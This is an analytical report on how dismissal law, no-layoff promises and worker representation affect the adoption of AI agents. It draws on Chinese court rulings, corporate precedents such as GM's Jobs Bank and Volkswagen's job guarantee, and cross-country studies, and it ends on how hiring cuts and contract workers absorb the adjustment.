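Chinese courts have been much less willing to accept AI as a reason for dismissal. China's Labor Contract Law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Employers have lost at least three cases in which they argued that AI was such a change.

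One case concerned a man in Beijing who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, closed his department and dismissed him later that year. An arbitration panel and two courts sided with him, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). They reasoned that a "major change" in the legal sense is one an employer cannot foresee or control, whereas adopting AI is its own business decision, so the employer should bear the risk. The employer had also failed to prove that it tried to agree on a different job with him.

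Zhou, a quality supervisor in Hangzhou, checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640) until the models took over that work. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, a 40% cut, and dismissed him when he refused. The courts held that a major change meant something like a relocation or a merger, and that the pay cut made the offer unreasonable, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The company had offered Zhou 311,695 yuan to leave. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports an award of more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000.

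The Hangzhou court published the case as a model in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it said in a separate statement that companies cannot unilaterally lay off employees or cut their pay because of technological progress. Zhou's lawyer said in The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026) that people are now far more willing to sue.

The third worker, a graphic designer in Guangzhou named Wei, had received 41,000 yuan in severance. A court ordered his former employer to pay 35,000 more, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). The judge said that companies should offer affected employees other posts or training before ending their contracts.

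All three employers had to pay money, and none of the reports describes a worker returning to his job. Zhou's award equals about ten months of his old salary. Such awards make replacing workers more expensive, but a company that expects an AI system to do the work for years may still think it worthwhile. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labor at Cornell University, told NPR that the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce its labor laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. Zhou is 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old.

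Chinese employers can also use collective redundancies, for which Article 41 of the same law lists major technological innovation as one of the grounds, as Taylor Wessing notes. The procedure applies to cuts of at least 20 people or 10% of the staff. The employer must consult the workforce, report to the labor authorities and first try changing contracts. An employer that replaces 200 claims handlers may therefore have a better legal case than one that replaces a single designer.

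The countries differ most on whether an employer's own decision to adopt AI can justify a dismissal. In the Chinese cases, the company could not dismiss the worker because adopting AI was its own decision. In Germany, such a decision can justify a dismissal, and French law names technological change as a ground for one. Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* draws this contrast.

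| | Where the employer must look | What it must offer | Technology as a ground for dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | The company's sites in Germany | A suitable vacancy, even on worse terms | Yes, if the need for the work has gone for good |
| France | The company and its group, in France | An equivalent post, or a lower one if the employee agrees | Yes |
| Italy (Rome ruling) | The company | Any post the worker can do | Yes, if the reorganization is genuine |
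| China (2025 and 2026 rulings) | Not precisely defined | A reasonable post or training | Not for the individual dismissals in these cases, but possible for collective ones |

Under Japan's four dismissal tests, as under the Chinese approach, a profitable employer would struggle to show that it had to cut staff.

### General Motors: paying people who had no work

A promise not to lay people off goes further than any of these laws, because the employer still owes a wage when it has no vacancy. General Motors made such a promise to its US factory workers in 1984. Under its contract with the United Auto Workers union, a worker with at least a year's service who lost a job to new machinery, outsourcing or higher productivity stayed on the payroll until the company found them another job. The program became known as the Jobs Bank, and GM committed up to $1 billion to it over six years.

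GM's Jobs Bank was meant for workers displaced by machines. At first it did not cover workers who lost their jobs because car sales fell, so GM could still lay people off in a slump. The 1990 contract largely closed that gap by limiting the number of weeks a worker could stay on layoff. After that, GM had to recall the worker or put him in the Jobs Bank, so the program now also protected workers from the company's decline.

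Some people in the Jobs Bank took courses or did community work, and others spent their shifts in a room with nothing to do. Workers could usually refuse a job at a distant plant. By early 2006 GM had about 7,500 people in the program, or 7% of its 113,000 US factory workers. Their pay and benefits cost GM roughly $750 million to $900 million a year, or $100,000 to $120,000 per person.

That year GM offered buyouts to all its US factory workers. Someone with at least ten years' service could get $140,000 for leaving and giving up retiree health care. GM would have spent at least as much keeping a worker in the Jobs Bank for 14 to 17 months. Around 35,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, took a buyout or early retirement.

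The Jobs Bank closed in early 2009, after the federal government made its elimination a target for the loans GM needed to survive. About 1,600 GM workers were still in it. GM filed for bankruptcy that June, but the Jobs Bank was not the main reason. Even at its 2006 cost, it would have accounted for less than a tenth of GM's $10.6 billion loss in 2005. The company was losing market share and closing plants, so workers entered the program faster than jobs opened for them.

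### Volkswagen: buying people out

In 1993 Volkswagen had roughly 100,000 workers in Germany, about 30,000 more than it needed. From January 1994 it shortened the working week by 20%, from 36 hours to 28.8, and promised no compulsory layoffs. Annual pay fell by more than a tenth, but the company spread bonuses over the year so that monthly pay hardly changed. The company and the union renewed the job guarantee repeatedly, even after the company returned to longer hours in 2006.

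On September 10, 2024, Volkswagen cancelled the agreement, which was due to run until 2029. Its finance chief said the European car market had shrunk and the company was missing sales of about 500,000 cars a year, the output of two plants. The cancellation would have allowed compulsory layoffs from July 2025. About 100,000 workers joined short strikes in December 2024.

The deal that followed, on December 20, restored the ban on compulsory layoffs until the end of 2030. In exchange, the union accepted more than 35,000 job cuts by then, over a quarter of the roughly 130,000 jobs at the German plants the deal covered. Workers also gave up a pay rise and some bonuses, and Volkswagen reduced its yearly intake of apprentices from 1,400 to 600. The company expected the deal to save €1.5 billion a year in labor costs.

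A cut of 35,000 jobs over six years is about 5,800 a year, or 4.5% of the workforce annually. The company can manage this with retirements and buyouts, especially since many of its workers are in their fifties. By June 2025, about 20,000 employees had agreed to leave by 2030 through severance or partial retirement.

Cutting jobs quickly through buyouts was expensive. Volkswagen had set aside €900 million for severance in mid-2024, before it cancelled its job guarantee. Buyouts also let employees choose whether to leave, and those who can easily find another job have the most reason to accept. A company that is automating may therefore lose a claims handler who could have become a fraud investigator and keep one who could not.

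### IBM and Southwest Airlines: dropping the promise

IBM's no-layoff practice was a custom from the company's early decades that employees relied on, though it was never part of a union contract. When demand for some products weakened in the 1980s, IBM retrained thousands of factory and office workers for sales and programming. It also offered employees money to retire early.

IBM's workforce fell from about 405,000 at the end of 1985 to 302,000 at the end of 1992, a decline of 4.1% a year that attrition, transfers and early retirement could cover without layoffs. Meanwhile, customers were replacing IBM's expensive mainframe computers with cheaper machines, and the company lost $5 billion in 1992. That December it warned that layoffs were likely. They began in 1993, when it lost another $8 billion, and by the end of 1994 IBM had about 220,000 employees. Its workforce shrank by 14.6% a year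 in 1993 and 1994, about three and a half times as fast as before.

Southwest Airlines dropped its no-layoff custom under much less pressure. It had not imposed layoffs or unpaid furloughs since it began flying in 1971. In 2020, during the pandemic, almost 17,000 employees, over a quarter of the staff, accepted offers to leave or take long periods off, and Southwest made no compulsory cuts. In February 2025 it announced that it would dismiss about 1,750 people, or 15% of its corporate staff. It had earned $465 million in profit in 2024, but the activist investor Elliott Management had been pressing it to cut costs and improve its returns.

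Southwest could probably have made the same cuts through attrition. The size of the cuts implied a corporate staff of about 11,700. If 8% of them had left each year, as in the illustrative firm, removing 1,750 posts would have taken just under two years. Southwest expected the cuts to save about $300 million in 2026. Waiting would have cost it close to $300 million in total, since on average about half of the surplus staff would still have been on the payroll over those two years. The airline could have afforded that, but its shareholders would have paid for it, and only custom prevented layoffs.

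Southwest's cuts may be the closest of these precedents for AI. The company was profitable, and it had surplus office staff, a modest number of posts to remove and time to remove them slowly. It did not attribute the cuts to AI, but an insurer with 1,000 surplus claims handlers would face the same decision.

### Lincoln Electric: cutting hours and pay

Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, put its employment guarantee in writing in 1958. The policy promised employees with a few years' service (three in later versions) at least 30 hours of work a week. It did not guarantee a particular job or rate of pay, and employees had to accept transfers, even to lower-paid work, and overtime when orders were strong. The company could end the guarantee with six months' notice.

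This arrangement makes labor costs flexible without changing the number of employees. If the factory works 50 hours a week in a boom and 30 in a slump, it can cut labor hours by 40% before it has to consider layoffs. Lincoln also paid most factory workers by the piece and shared profits through a yearly bonus, which nearly doubled a worker's pay in good years and shrank when profits fell.

In the recession of the early 1980s, Lincoln Electric's sales dropped by about 40%, and the company cut hours to around 30 a week. It also asked factory workers to volunteer to sell a small welding machine, and about 50 volunteers brought in about $10 million in new business. In the 2009 recession, Lincoln again reduced hours and offered buyouts but made no layoffs under its guarantee. It is less clear whether the guarantee still exists in its old form in 2026, so the evidence for it is strongest up to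 2009.

Workers paid for this security in lost wages. Someone whose week shrinks from 50 hours to 30 loses at least 40% of her pay, and more if the extra hours earned overtime rates. A worker with a mortgage may prefer the risk of a layoff, especially if she is senior enough to expect others to be laid off first.

### Why some promises lasted longer

Five well-known companies allow a rough comparison, but they are too few to prove what makes a no-layoff promise last, and none of them was replacing office work with AI.

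| Employer | Form of the promise | Main pressure | Hours and pay | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Motors | Union contract, 1984 | Falling sales, plant closures | Mostly fixed | Ended in 2009 |
| Volkswagen | Union agreement, 1994 | Falling European demand | Flexible at first, less so later | Cancelled in 2024, then restored until 2030 with 35,000 cuts |
| IBM | Custom | Collapse of mainframe sales | Mostly fixed | Dropped in 1993 |
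| Southwest Airlines | Custom | Investors wanted higher profits | Mostly fixed for office staff | Dropped in 2025 |
| Lincoln Electric | Written policy with conditions | Recessions | Very flexible | Kept through 2009 |

Lasting falls in demand did the most damage because they removed both the vacancies needed for redeployment and the profits that paid for idle workers. Lincoln's slumps were as deep but ended within a few years. When a healthy company automates, its sales can hold up or grow while the work disappears, so it can afford to keep its no-layoff promise for longer than IBM or GM could. But a company that can afford to keep its promise may still break it, as Southwest did.

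Large job cuts lead to layoffs mainly when they have to happen quickly. Volkswagen is removing over a quarter of the jobs covered, but it can avoid dismissals by spreading the cuts over six years and offering buyouts. IBM shrank by a quarter over seven years without layoffs, then by a similar proportion in two years with layoffs.

The customs at IBM and Southwest lasted longer than the contracts at GM and Volkswagen, but a custom can survive for decades because nobody has a strong reason to break it. Contracts make a difference when the employer wants to end the protection. Volkswagen had to give notice and then negotiate with a union that could strike, and its workers got six more years of protection. GM's workers got buyouts before the program ended. Southwest's office staff had nothing to bargain with, so the airline set the terms. The contracts didn't stop GM or Volkswagen from shrinking,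 but they made it more expensive.

Flexible hours and pay are the hardest feature to copy when AI takes over the work. In the illustrative firm, the agents remove 1,000 of 10,000 posts, a tenth of the work. If everyone went from 40 hours to 36 and took 10% less pay, the firm could keep all its staff at no extra wage cost. But, as with the 32-hour week, only some of the surplus handlers could take over the hours that other departments gave up. The firm would also have to ask the 8,000 people outside the claims group, whose jobs had not changed, to accept a permanent pay cut, whereas Lincoln's workers accepted shorter weeks in slumps because they expected the hours to come back.

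## Do these arrangements slow the adoption of AI?

Firms in countries with strict dismissal law use less AI than similar firms elsewhere, though the law may not be the reason. Workplaces with a union or works council use about as much advanced technology as others, and often more. A no-layoff commitment probably delays the adoption of AI agents that eliminate positions, but this is inferred from arithmetic and a few historical examples, not measured.

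### Why protection might deter employers

An employer that replaces people with AI agents pays for the agents and, unless enough people leave on their own, for the departures too. *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) uses 250 restructuring plans at large firms to estimate the cost of departures. The estimate is 31 months of average salary in Germany, 7 in the United States, and 2 to 3 in Denmark and Switzerland.

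Suppose a claims handler earns $60,000 a year and an AI agent can do her work for $20,000. Replacing her saves $40,000 a year. The last column gives the most the AI agent could cost for the insurer to recover its dismissal costs within three years.

| Restructuring cost as in | Cost per worker | Time to recover it | Highest yearly cost of the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark (2.5 months' pay) | $12,500 | 4 months | $55,800 |
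| United States (7 months) | $35,000 | 10.5 months | $48,300 |
| Germany (31 months) | $155,000 | 3.9 years | $8,300 |

The German insurer can avoid much of this cost by waiting. In the illustrative firm, the average surplus worker stays for 1.56 years before attrition or a move to another job empties her post, and her wages over that time come to about $94,000. That is more than it would cost to dismiss her in the United States but less than in Germany, so on these figures an American firm would dismiss her and a German firm would wait. The German firm would have little reason to pay for an agent until her post was empty.

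The European Commission's *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) models how firms decide whether to adopt new technology. Firms differ in productivity, and restructuring costs raise the productivity a firm needs for adoption to be profitable. Some firms that adopt the technology grow and others shrink. Very productive large firms may choose not to adopt it if restructuring costs rise with firm size.

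Workers who are hard to dismiss may also claim part of the gain from automation, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose an insurer spends $3 million connecting an AI agent to its claims system and expects to save $1 million a year for five years, a profit of $2 million. The remaining handlers, who check the agent's work, know that the insurer can't recover the $3 million. If they use their position to win raises worth half the yearly saving, the insurer gets back only $2.5 million and loses $500,000. An insurer that foresees this may not invest.

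Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) point out in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* that hold-up is less of a threat if a contract fixes pay in advance or if the technology needs few people to run it. Renting also reduces the threat, because an insurer that pays for an AI agent by the month has committed less money than a carmaker that has bought robots, although the insurer still has to pay to connect the agent to its own systems.

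Delay alone can deter employers from adopting AI. An employer that must consult a works council or get its agreement waits longer for its savings, and some projects are no longer worth pursuing.

### Why protection might speed adoption

Employers can hire more workers in a boom and dismiss them in a slump, but they have to keep paying for machines they have bought. Strict dismissal law reduces this advantage of employing people, so it may make machines more attractive. Strong unions can have a similar effect by raising pay, but higher pay also makes the firm's products more expensive, and a firm that sells less needs fewer machines as well as fewer workers.

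There is some evidence that firms put less effort into saving labor when they can adjust their staff more easily. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied European reforms between 2000 and 2016 that loosened the rules on temporary workers. Afterward, the share of innovative firms that introduced new products rose by 15% from its previous level, while the share that specialized in new production processes, which often aim to cut labor costs, fell by 35%. The reforms concerned temporary contracts, so looser protection for permanent employees may not have the same effect.

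Workers with secure jobs may also be more useful to an employer that is automating. A claims handler knows which rules have unwritten exceptions and which garages inflate their bills, and an AI agent needs much of this knowledge to do her job. If she expects the agent to replace her, she has good reason to keep it to herself. Belloc and colleagues argue that worker representatives can ease this fear by holding the employer to its promises. Job security also makes training more worthwhile for her and her employer, because both expect her to stay long enough to use it.

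Insecurity can also lead workers to use AI more. Canton cites Dutch research by Baarsma and Ribas Santolim that links AI use to how much competition workers feel in the labor market. But using AI to keep up with colleagues is different from helping an employer do without you. An insecure handler might readily use a writing assistant but hesitate to explain the exceptions.

An insurer could run an experiment to test whether job security leads workers to share more of what they know. It could promise two years of security to randomly chosen claims teams, then ask every team to document its exceptions and correct an AI agent's mistakes. If the secure teams documented more and their agents made fewer errors as a result, the savings would offset part of the cost of a no-layoff commitment. Belloc and colleagues used surveys of managers, which can show that workplaces with worker representatives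 share more information, but not what any worker held back.

### Strict dismissal law and AI use across countries

Canton (2026), *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, reports the most direct test of the deterrence argument. Canton, an economist at the European Commission who wrote the paper with the model of restructuring costs, combined a 2025 survey of firms in Europe and beyond with the OECD's 0-to-6 index of how strictly each country regulates collective dismissals. The analysis covers 12,096 firms and accounts for differences in productivity, industry, size, exports and how easily firms can find skilled staff.

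The table gives the difference in the chance that a firm uses each technology, in percentage points.

| | AI | Digital security | Cloud computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One point stricter on the index | −9.5 | −9.9 | −1.9 (could be chance) |
| Start-up | +17.1 | +9.3 | +9.8 |
| Fast-growing firm | +3.2 | +2.2 | +2.5 |

The 9.5-point gap is large, since only about 13% of Dutch firms in the survey used AI. Canton's explanation is that AI forces a firm to redistribute tasks and retrain or dismiss people, whereas cloud computing fits into the existing organization.

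The result for digital security is hard to reconcile with this. A firm that buys better protection against hackers may have to change its passwords and training, but it rarely has to dismiss anyone. Yet strict dismissal law is associated with as large a gap in the adoption of digital security as of AI. Security may take more reorganizing than it seems to, but it is more likely that countries with strict dismissal law differ from the others in ways that hold back both technologies, such as weaker management or less awareness of what the technology can do. The index has one value per country, so even with 12,096 firms, the comparison is between a few dozen countries at most.

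AI use differs most between countries among large firms, and it rises more steeply with firm size in countries where dismissal is easier. This fits Canton's account better, because large firms have the most existing staff to reorganize and would pay the most to do it through layoffs. Small firms can often build AI into their work from the start.

The same pattern by size appears in *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workers in the United States and six European countries. Americans were more likely than Europeans to use AI, but only at workplaces with more than ten employees, and use rose less steeply with workplace size in Germany, France and Italy than in the United States. But it rose steeply in the Netherlands, where by Canton's figures restructuring costs about 2.6 years' pay per worker, as much as in Germany. Canton puts Dutch firms behind those in other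 European countries in adopting AI, while Bick and colleagues count the Netherlands among Europe's heavier users.

### Why American workers use AI more

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI at work, compared with 32% of Europeans, according to Bick and colleagues. The gap averaged 10.9 percentage points over their two surveys, and differences in age, education, occupation, industry and workplace size accounted for 6.1 of those points. Swedes would use AI about as much as Americans if they had the same mix of jobs and workplaces.

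Employer encouragement to use AI accounted for most of the rest of the gap. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. Encouragement and the mix of workers and workplaces together accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries, and for 67% in the UK.

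Bick and colleagues did not examine dismissal law, and their results leave little for it to explain directly. It could still matter indirectly, if employers who cannot easily cut posts see less point in promoting AI. Their questions about management also touch on internal labor markets, asking workers whether pay rewarded performance, whether promotion depended on performance rather than length of service, and whether the employer acted on poor work. A one-standard-deviation increase on this scale was associated with a 9.6-point rise in AI use. The link disappeared once they accounted for encouragement, tools and training, which suggests that firms with performance-based management use more AI mainly because they promote it.

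A firm that promotes by seniority and rarely dismisses anyone would score low on this scale. That could be one reason for Japan's low adoption of AI. But such a firm can still encourage its staff to use AI, and a promise not to lay anyone off may make that easier for managers.

### Industries where staff change often

Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the effects of dismissal law from those of other national differences. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, partly avoided this problem by comparing industries within each country. They reasoned that dismissal rules matter more in industries where firms hire and lose staff often. If strict rules hold back AI, those industries should lag furthest behind in the strictest countries. They measured turnover in the United States, where European rules could not have affected it.

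The data come from the European Union's statistical office and cover 24 industries in 15 countries between 2021 and 2025. The share of firms that used at least three kinds of AI rose from about 3% to 15%. In high-turnover industries, strict employment protection was associated with a smaller share of such firms, and the relationship was unlikely to be due to chance. Strict protection was not clearly associated with a larger share of firms that used no AI. So strict rules did not seem to stop firms from trying AI, but firms under them used it in fewer ways.

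That pattern makes sense if reorganization is the obstacle. A firm can try a translation tool without changing anyone's job, but it can hardly use AI in several parts of its business without moving people around. The result held when Cette and colleagues dropped countries or industries one at a time, and when they used other measures of how exposed an industry is to dismissal rules. The estimate for 2025 alone was slightly larger but less certain.

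One part of the reasoning is hard to reconcile with the no-layoff condition. High turnover increases absorption capacity, so dismissal rules should matter less in such an industry, at least to a firm that only wants to shrink. The explanation may be that the index also covers rules on hiring and temporary contracts, which matter to hotels and other employers that constantly replace staff, whether or not they are cutting posts.

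Strict job protection was only one of several influences on AI adoption. Firms used more AI in industries that had invested more in management and computer skills, and less where they lacked suitable data or expertise.

### Robots under strict and loose dismissal law

The record of robot adoption is longer than that of AI adoption. In *Robots and Labor Regulation*, Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2021) studied eight groups of industries, mostly in manufacturing, in 18 European countries and the United States from 2006 to 2016. They scored each country's dismissal law on nine features and measured how many robots each industry added per worker.

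Industries in countries with strict dismissal law added fewer robots. The gap was smaller in capital-intensive industries, and in the most capital-intensive ones strict law had little net effect. Traverso and colleagues interpret this as the result of two opposing effects. Strict law makes any large investment riskier, because a firm cannot easily cut staff if the investment fails. But in a plant full of expensive machinery, workers who can stop production have more bargaining power, and robots reduce that power.

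They then separated rules about whether an employer may dismiss someone from rules about the procedure it must follow. Only the first kind was associated with fewer robots. This suggests that requiring a valid reason for dismissal discourages automation, while notice periods and paperwork have little effect. If the same holds for AI, a notice clause like that of New York's hotel workers would slow adoption less than the Chinese rulings that adopting AI is not in itself a reason to dismiss someone.

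Insurers and most other office employers own little machinery, like the industries that had fewer robots under strict law. This evidence suggests they would also adopt agents more slowly under strict law. But renting software is a much smaller commitment than building a robot line, and it may be less risky. Traverso and colleagues also warn that their results do not prove cause and effect, because governments that expected automation might have changed their laws beforehand.

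### Unions and works councils

Most of the evidence links worker representation to higher adoption. Belloc and colleagues used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces with at least ten employees across the European Union. About a quarter had a union, works council or similar body. After allowing for differences in size, age, industry, country and other characteristics, these workplaces were 1.4 percentage points more likely than the others to use robots, which 7% of all workplaces had. They were also 3.8 points more likely to use software that analyzes data to improve production or services, which 45% had.

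Labor rigidity does not seem to explain the link between employee representation and automation. The link was no stronger where representatives had a say in dismissals, and it was weaker in countries with strict employment protection. Most of it disappeared once Belloc and colleagues controlled for representatives' influence on training, working time and the organization of work, which suggests that representation encourages automation through that influence. Consistent with the theory of hold-up, the link was also stronger in countries that set pay centrally, where workplace representatives have less power to claim the gains for their members.

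Firms that adopt new technology may be more likely to have works councils for other reasons, so Belloc and colleagues compared Italian firms just below and just above 15 employees, the size above which workers have the right to set up a representative body. Representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no clear effect on robots. Firms with representation trained workers more and changed their production processes more often, but hiring, departures and total employment did not differ. The results varied with the technology and the estimation method. Italian firms above the threshold also face stricter dismissal rules. Belloc and colleagues accounted for other regulations that start there, but the effects of two rules that begin at almost the same firm size are hard to separate.

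German works councils look less favorable to technology. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) uses a 2016 survey that asked employers to rate, from 1 to 10, how well equipped they were with digital technology compared with others in their industry. Workplaces with a works council scored about 0.3 points lower than otherwise similar workplaces without one, at 5.8 instead of 6.1. Before adjusting for such differences, they scored higher because they were larger.

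The gap varied with the kind of work. Where no jobs were physically demanding, workplaces with a works council scored 5.9 and those without one 6.3. Where all jobs were demanding, those with a works council scored slightly higher, at 5.7 against 5.6. Works councils have a legal duty to protect health, so they have good reason to support machines that do the lifting. The difference between workplaces with and without a works council is uncertain, because it shrank when Genz and colleagues matched workplaces more strictly. They draw no conclusion about cause and effect. Some workers may have elected a works council because they heard that digital technology was coming.

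An insurer's works council is probably less enthusiastic about AI agents than a foundry's is about robots, because claims handling is not physically demanding. The council also has a strong position under German law, since an employer needs its consent for technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. That probably includes an agent that records how claims handlers respond to its suggestions. The council can also use this right to bargain over training or job security.

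However, a gap of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is small, and so are the differences that Belloc and colleagues found. The two studies may also measure different things. A works council might help an employer decide to buy a tool, as the European survey suggests, but still slow its wider use.

In a 2024 German survey that Bick and colleagues cite, employees were almost twice as likely to use AI programs that their firm had formally introduced. Consent rules apply mainly to formal introduction. A claims handler who quietly asks a free chatbot to draft a letter does not wait for the works council, but an AI agent that pays claims needs access to the insurer's systems, so the insurer can hardly introduce it informally.

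Workers' own influence also matters, whether or not they have a formal body. In the 2024 survey of 35 European countries, people in jobs suited to generative AI were more likely to use it if they had a say in workplace decisions, according to *From Exposure to Adoption*. Workplace size did not strengthen the link between having a suitable job and using generative AI. This contrasts with Canton's results, though a worker using a chatbot is not the same as a firm reporting that it uses AI.

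### The OECD and the unions

The OECD warns that overly strict dismissal rules can hinder technology adoption, and in its 2025 economic outlook it called them a "potential key reason" why continental Europe lags the United States in high-tech industries. The Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, rejected this view in *Employment Protection Works* (2026).

TUAC attributes Europe's low investment in AI to fragmented capital markets, a shortage of venture capital and less public research funding than in the United States. It points out that countries with very different levels of job protection invest similarly little in AI. It also cites OECD work finding that firms' willingness to take risks depends more on finance, ownership and the quality of management than on employment protection.

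These are good explanations of why most leading AI developers are American. They explain less about why an insurer in Milan uses AI less than one in Chicago, since, as Bick and colleagues note, both can buy the same tools at similar prices. TUAC agrees with Bick and colleagues about management. TUAC wrote before Cette and colleagues published their results, which compare industries within each country and so are harder to dismiss as differences between countries.

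TUAC also cites an OECD study of a 2015 Italian reform that weakened job protection in firms with more than 15 employees. Productivity at those firms rose by an average of 1% a year over the next five years. TUAC uses the study to show that workers' share of income fell, but it is also some of the better evidence that strict protection lowers productivity, because it measures what happened after a change in the law. It doesn't show whether new technology caused the gain. The firms may instead have replaced less productive workers or got more effort from workers who feared losing their jobs.

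### No-layoff commitments and the timing of adoption

Firms that make a no-layoff commitment may be more profitable or better managed than others, so in a simple comparison the effects of good management could look like effects of the commitment. None of the studies above measures such commitments separately.

The illustrative firm gives a rough idea of the delay. If it installs each agent only when a post becomes empty, the average agent arrives 1.56 years later than it could have. If half as many people leave, the average delay is 3.1 years. If displaced workers fill half the openings elsewhere instead of a quarter, the delay is about one year. So a firm that is good at redeploying workers can keep its no-layoff promise with little delay in adopting AI.

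A firm that avoids layoffs might still install all its AI agents at once if they do more than save wages. An insurer whose agents settle claims overnight may gain customers, and it can assign surplus claims handlers to backlogs until they move to other jobs in the firm or leave. This is more likely when the agents are cheap, because the firm then pays little extra to have both agents and workers.

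Unions have sometimes given up control over technology in return for job security. New York's printers and the West Coast dockworkers had the power to block or slow new machines, and they agreed to them in exchange for guaranteed jobs or income. These guarantees sped up adoption compared with continued resistance, though probably not compared with having no union at all. Claims handlers without a union can't refuse an AI agent outright, so their employer would get less in return for the same promise. It might get better cooperation, if the argument about shared knowledge is right.

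### AI that assists workers and agents that remove posts

Dismissal costs should matter a great deal when a firm considers an AI agent that settles claims alone, but hardly at all when the tool only helps claims handlers write letters, because the handlers keep their jobs. Most of the evidence concerns tools that assist workers, or older machines.

| Study | Arrangement measured | Technology | Years |
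| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canton | Law on collective dismissals | AI of any kind | 2025 |
| Cette and colleagues | Law on hiring and dismissal | Seven kinds of AI | 2021–2025 |
| Bick and colleagues | None directly | Generative AI | 2025–2026 |
| Traverso and colleagues | Dismissal law | Industrial robots | 2006–2016 |
| Belloc and colleagues | Unions, works councils and similar bodies | Robots and data analysis | 2019 |
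| Genz and colleagues | Works councils | Digital technology | 2016 |

This makes Canton's result more puzzling. If firms in 2025 used AI mainly to help people with their tasks, as US firms do, they had few layoffs to pay for, so strict dismissal law should have made little difference to adoption. Either firms were anticipating later job cuts, or something else about those countries slowed adoption. The results on breadth of use fit the theory better, since a firm that uses AI in many ways is closer to reorganizing its work.

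For the same reason, the effect of dismissal law could grow as agents spread. A firm can ignore layoff costs when it buys a writing assistant, but they become one of the largest items in its budget when it buys an agent to replace a department. Employers in countries with strict dismissal law could wait for attrition, give agents only new work, or set up new units without existing staff. In Canton's data, start-ups are already 17 percentage points more likely than other firms to use AI, and they have no old departments to protect. If they take business from established insurers, strict law will have slowed adoption at the firms it binds without slowing it much in the industry.

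The European data cover seven kinds of AI, and the closest to agents is software that automates workflows. But that category also includes software that only helps people make decisions, so the data can't show whether strict employment law discourages the automation or the decision support.

Most of these studies also observe firms at only one point in time, so they can't distinguish late adoption from refusal to adopt. If German insurers adopt agents two years after American ones, a survey in the first year will show a wide gap and a survey five years later may show none. A two-year delay would give many more handlers time to retire or move, while a permanent gap could put the insurer out of business. Researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years, record when each firm introduced each agent and which posts it cut as a result, and compare firms with and without a no-layoff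 commitment before and after adoption.

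## Who bears the adjustment when existing employees are protected?

When a firm shrinks without layoffs, the loss falls mostly on people it never hires and on the temporary staff, freelancers and suppliers its promises do not cover. But American employers, who can dismiss most people easily, have also responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young workers. So job protection is probably not the main reason entrants lose out.

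### What a no-layoff promise does to hiring

The illustrative firm has 10,000 staff, and 8% of them leave each year, so it normally hires 800 people a year to stay the same size. While it removes 320 posts a year without layoffs, it hires only 480, or 40% fewer. Half of the missing openings are claims-handling posts that the firm leaves empty, and the other half are jobs in other departments that go to displaced handlers instead of outsiders. After about three years the firm has 9,000 staff and hires 720 people a year, 10% fewer than before it deployed the agents. People who graduate during those three years have a much worse chance of being hired than those who graduate just afterward, much like the young entrants in the German robot study and the Japanese graduates of the 1990s.

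Entrants would bear some of the adjustment under layoffs too. If the firm dismissed 1,000 handlers on the first day, it would hire about 2,250 people over the same period instead of 1,500. But entrants would then compete with 1,000 experienced handlers for those jobs and for similar ones at other insurers.

People whom a firm never hires get no notice, severance, retraining or short-time pay, because these depend on already having a job. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, who study AI and hiring in Sweden, point out that recent graduates may not have worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance, so they may not appear in the benefit system at all. People who were never hired also have no vote on a union contract, which may be one reason negotiators accept attrition so readily.

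The firm also bears part of the adjustment, but later. In an internal labor market, this year's trainees are the adjusters of five years from now, so a firm that hired 40% fewer of them will have to promote less experienced people or recruit outside. An experiment in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could happen. A language model was asked to redesign 80 British civil service teams around AI, with fewer staff. It proposed cutting headcount by 6.4%, removing posts in junior and middle grades. The civil service has not adopted these proposals.

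### Temporary staff, freelancers and suppliers

Temporary contracts let a firm remove more posts without layoffs. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 claims handlers have contracts that end within a year. About 16 of them would have left anyway, so if the insurer renews none of the contracts, it can remove up to 184 more posts in the first year, for a total of about 500 instead of 320. It can also cancel its contract with an outside call center, which may then lay off its own staff while the insurer reports no layoffs.

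In February 2025, DBS, Singapore's largest bank, said it expected to cut about 4,000 temporary and contract posts over three years as AI took over more of the work. It planned to let the contracts run out and did not expect to cut permanent staff. The bank then had about 41,000 staff, including 8,000 to 9,000 temporary and contract workers, so the cuts would remove nearly half of that group.

The bank treats its permanent employees differently. In August 2026 it launched a career advisory service for employees whose roles change as AI spreads (Human Resources Online, *DBS & IBF sign MOU to build AI skills across the bank*, 2026). It was also hiring more people for AI and data roles, according to an interview with its head of human resources (Cheong, *Ask what AI can do for you*, 2026).

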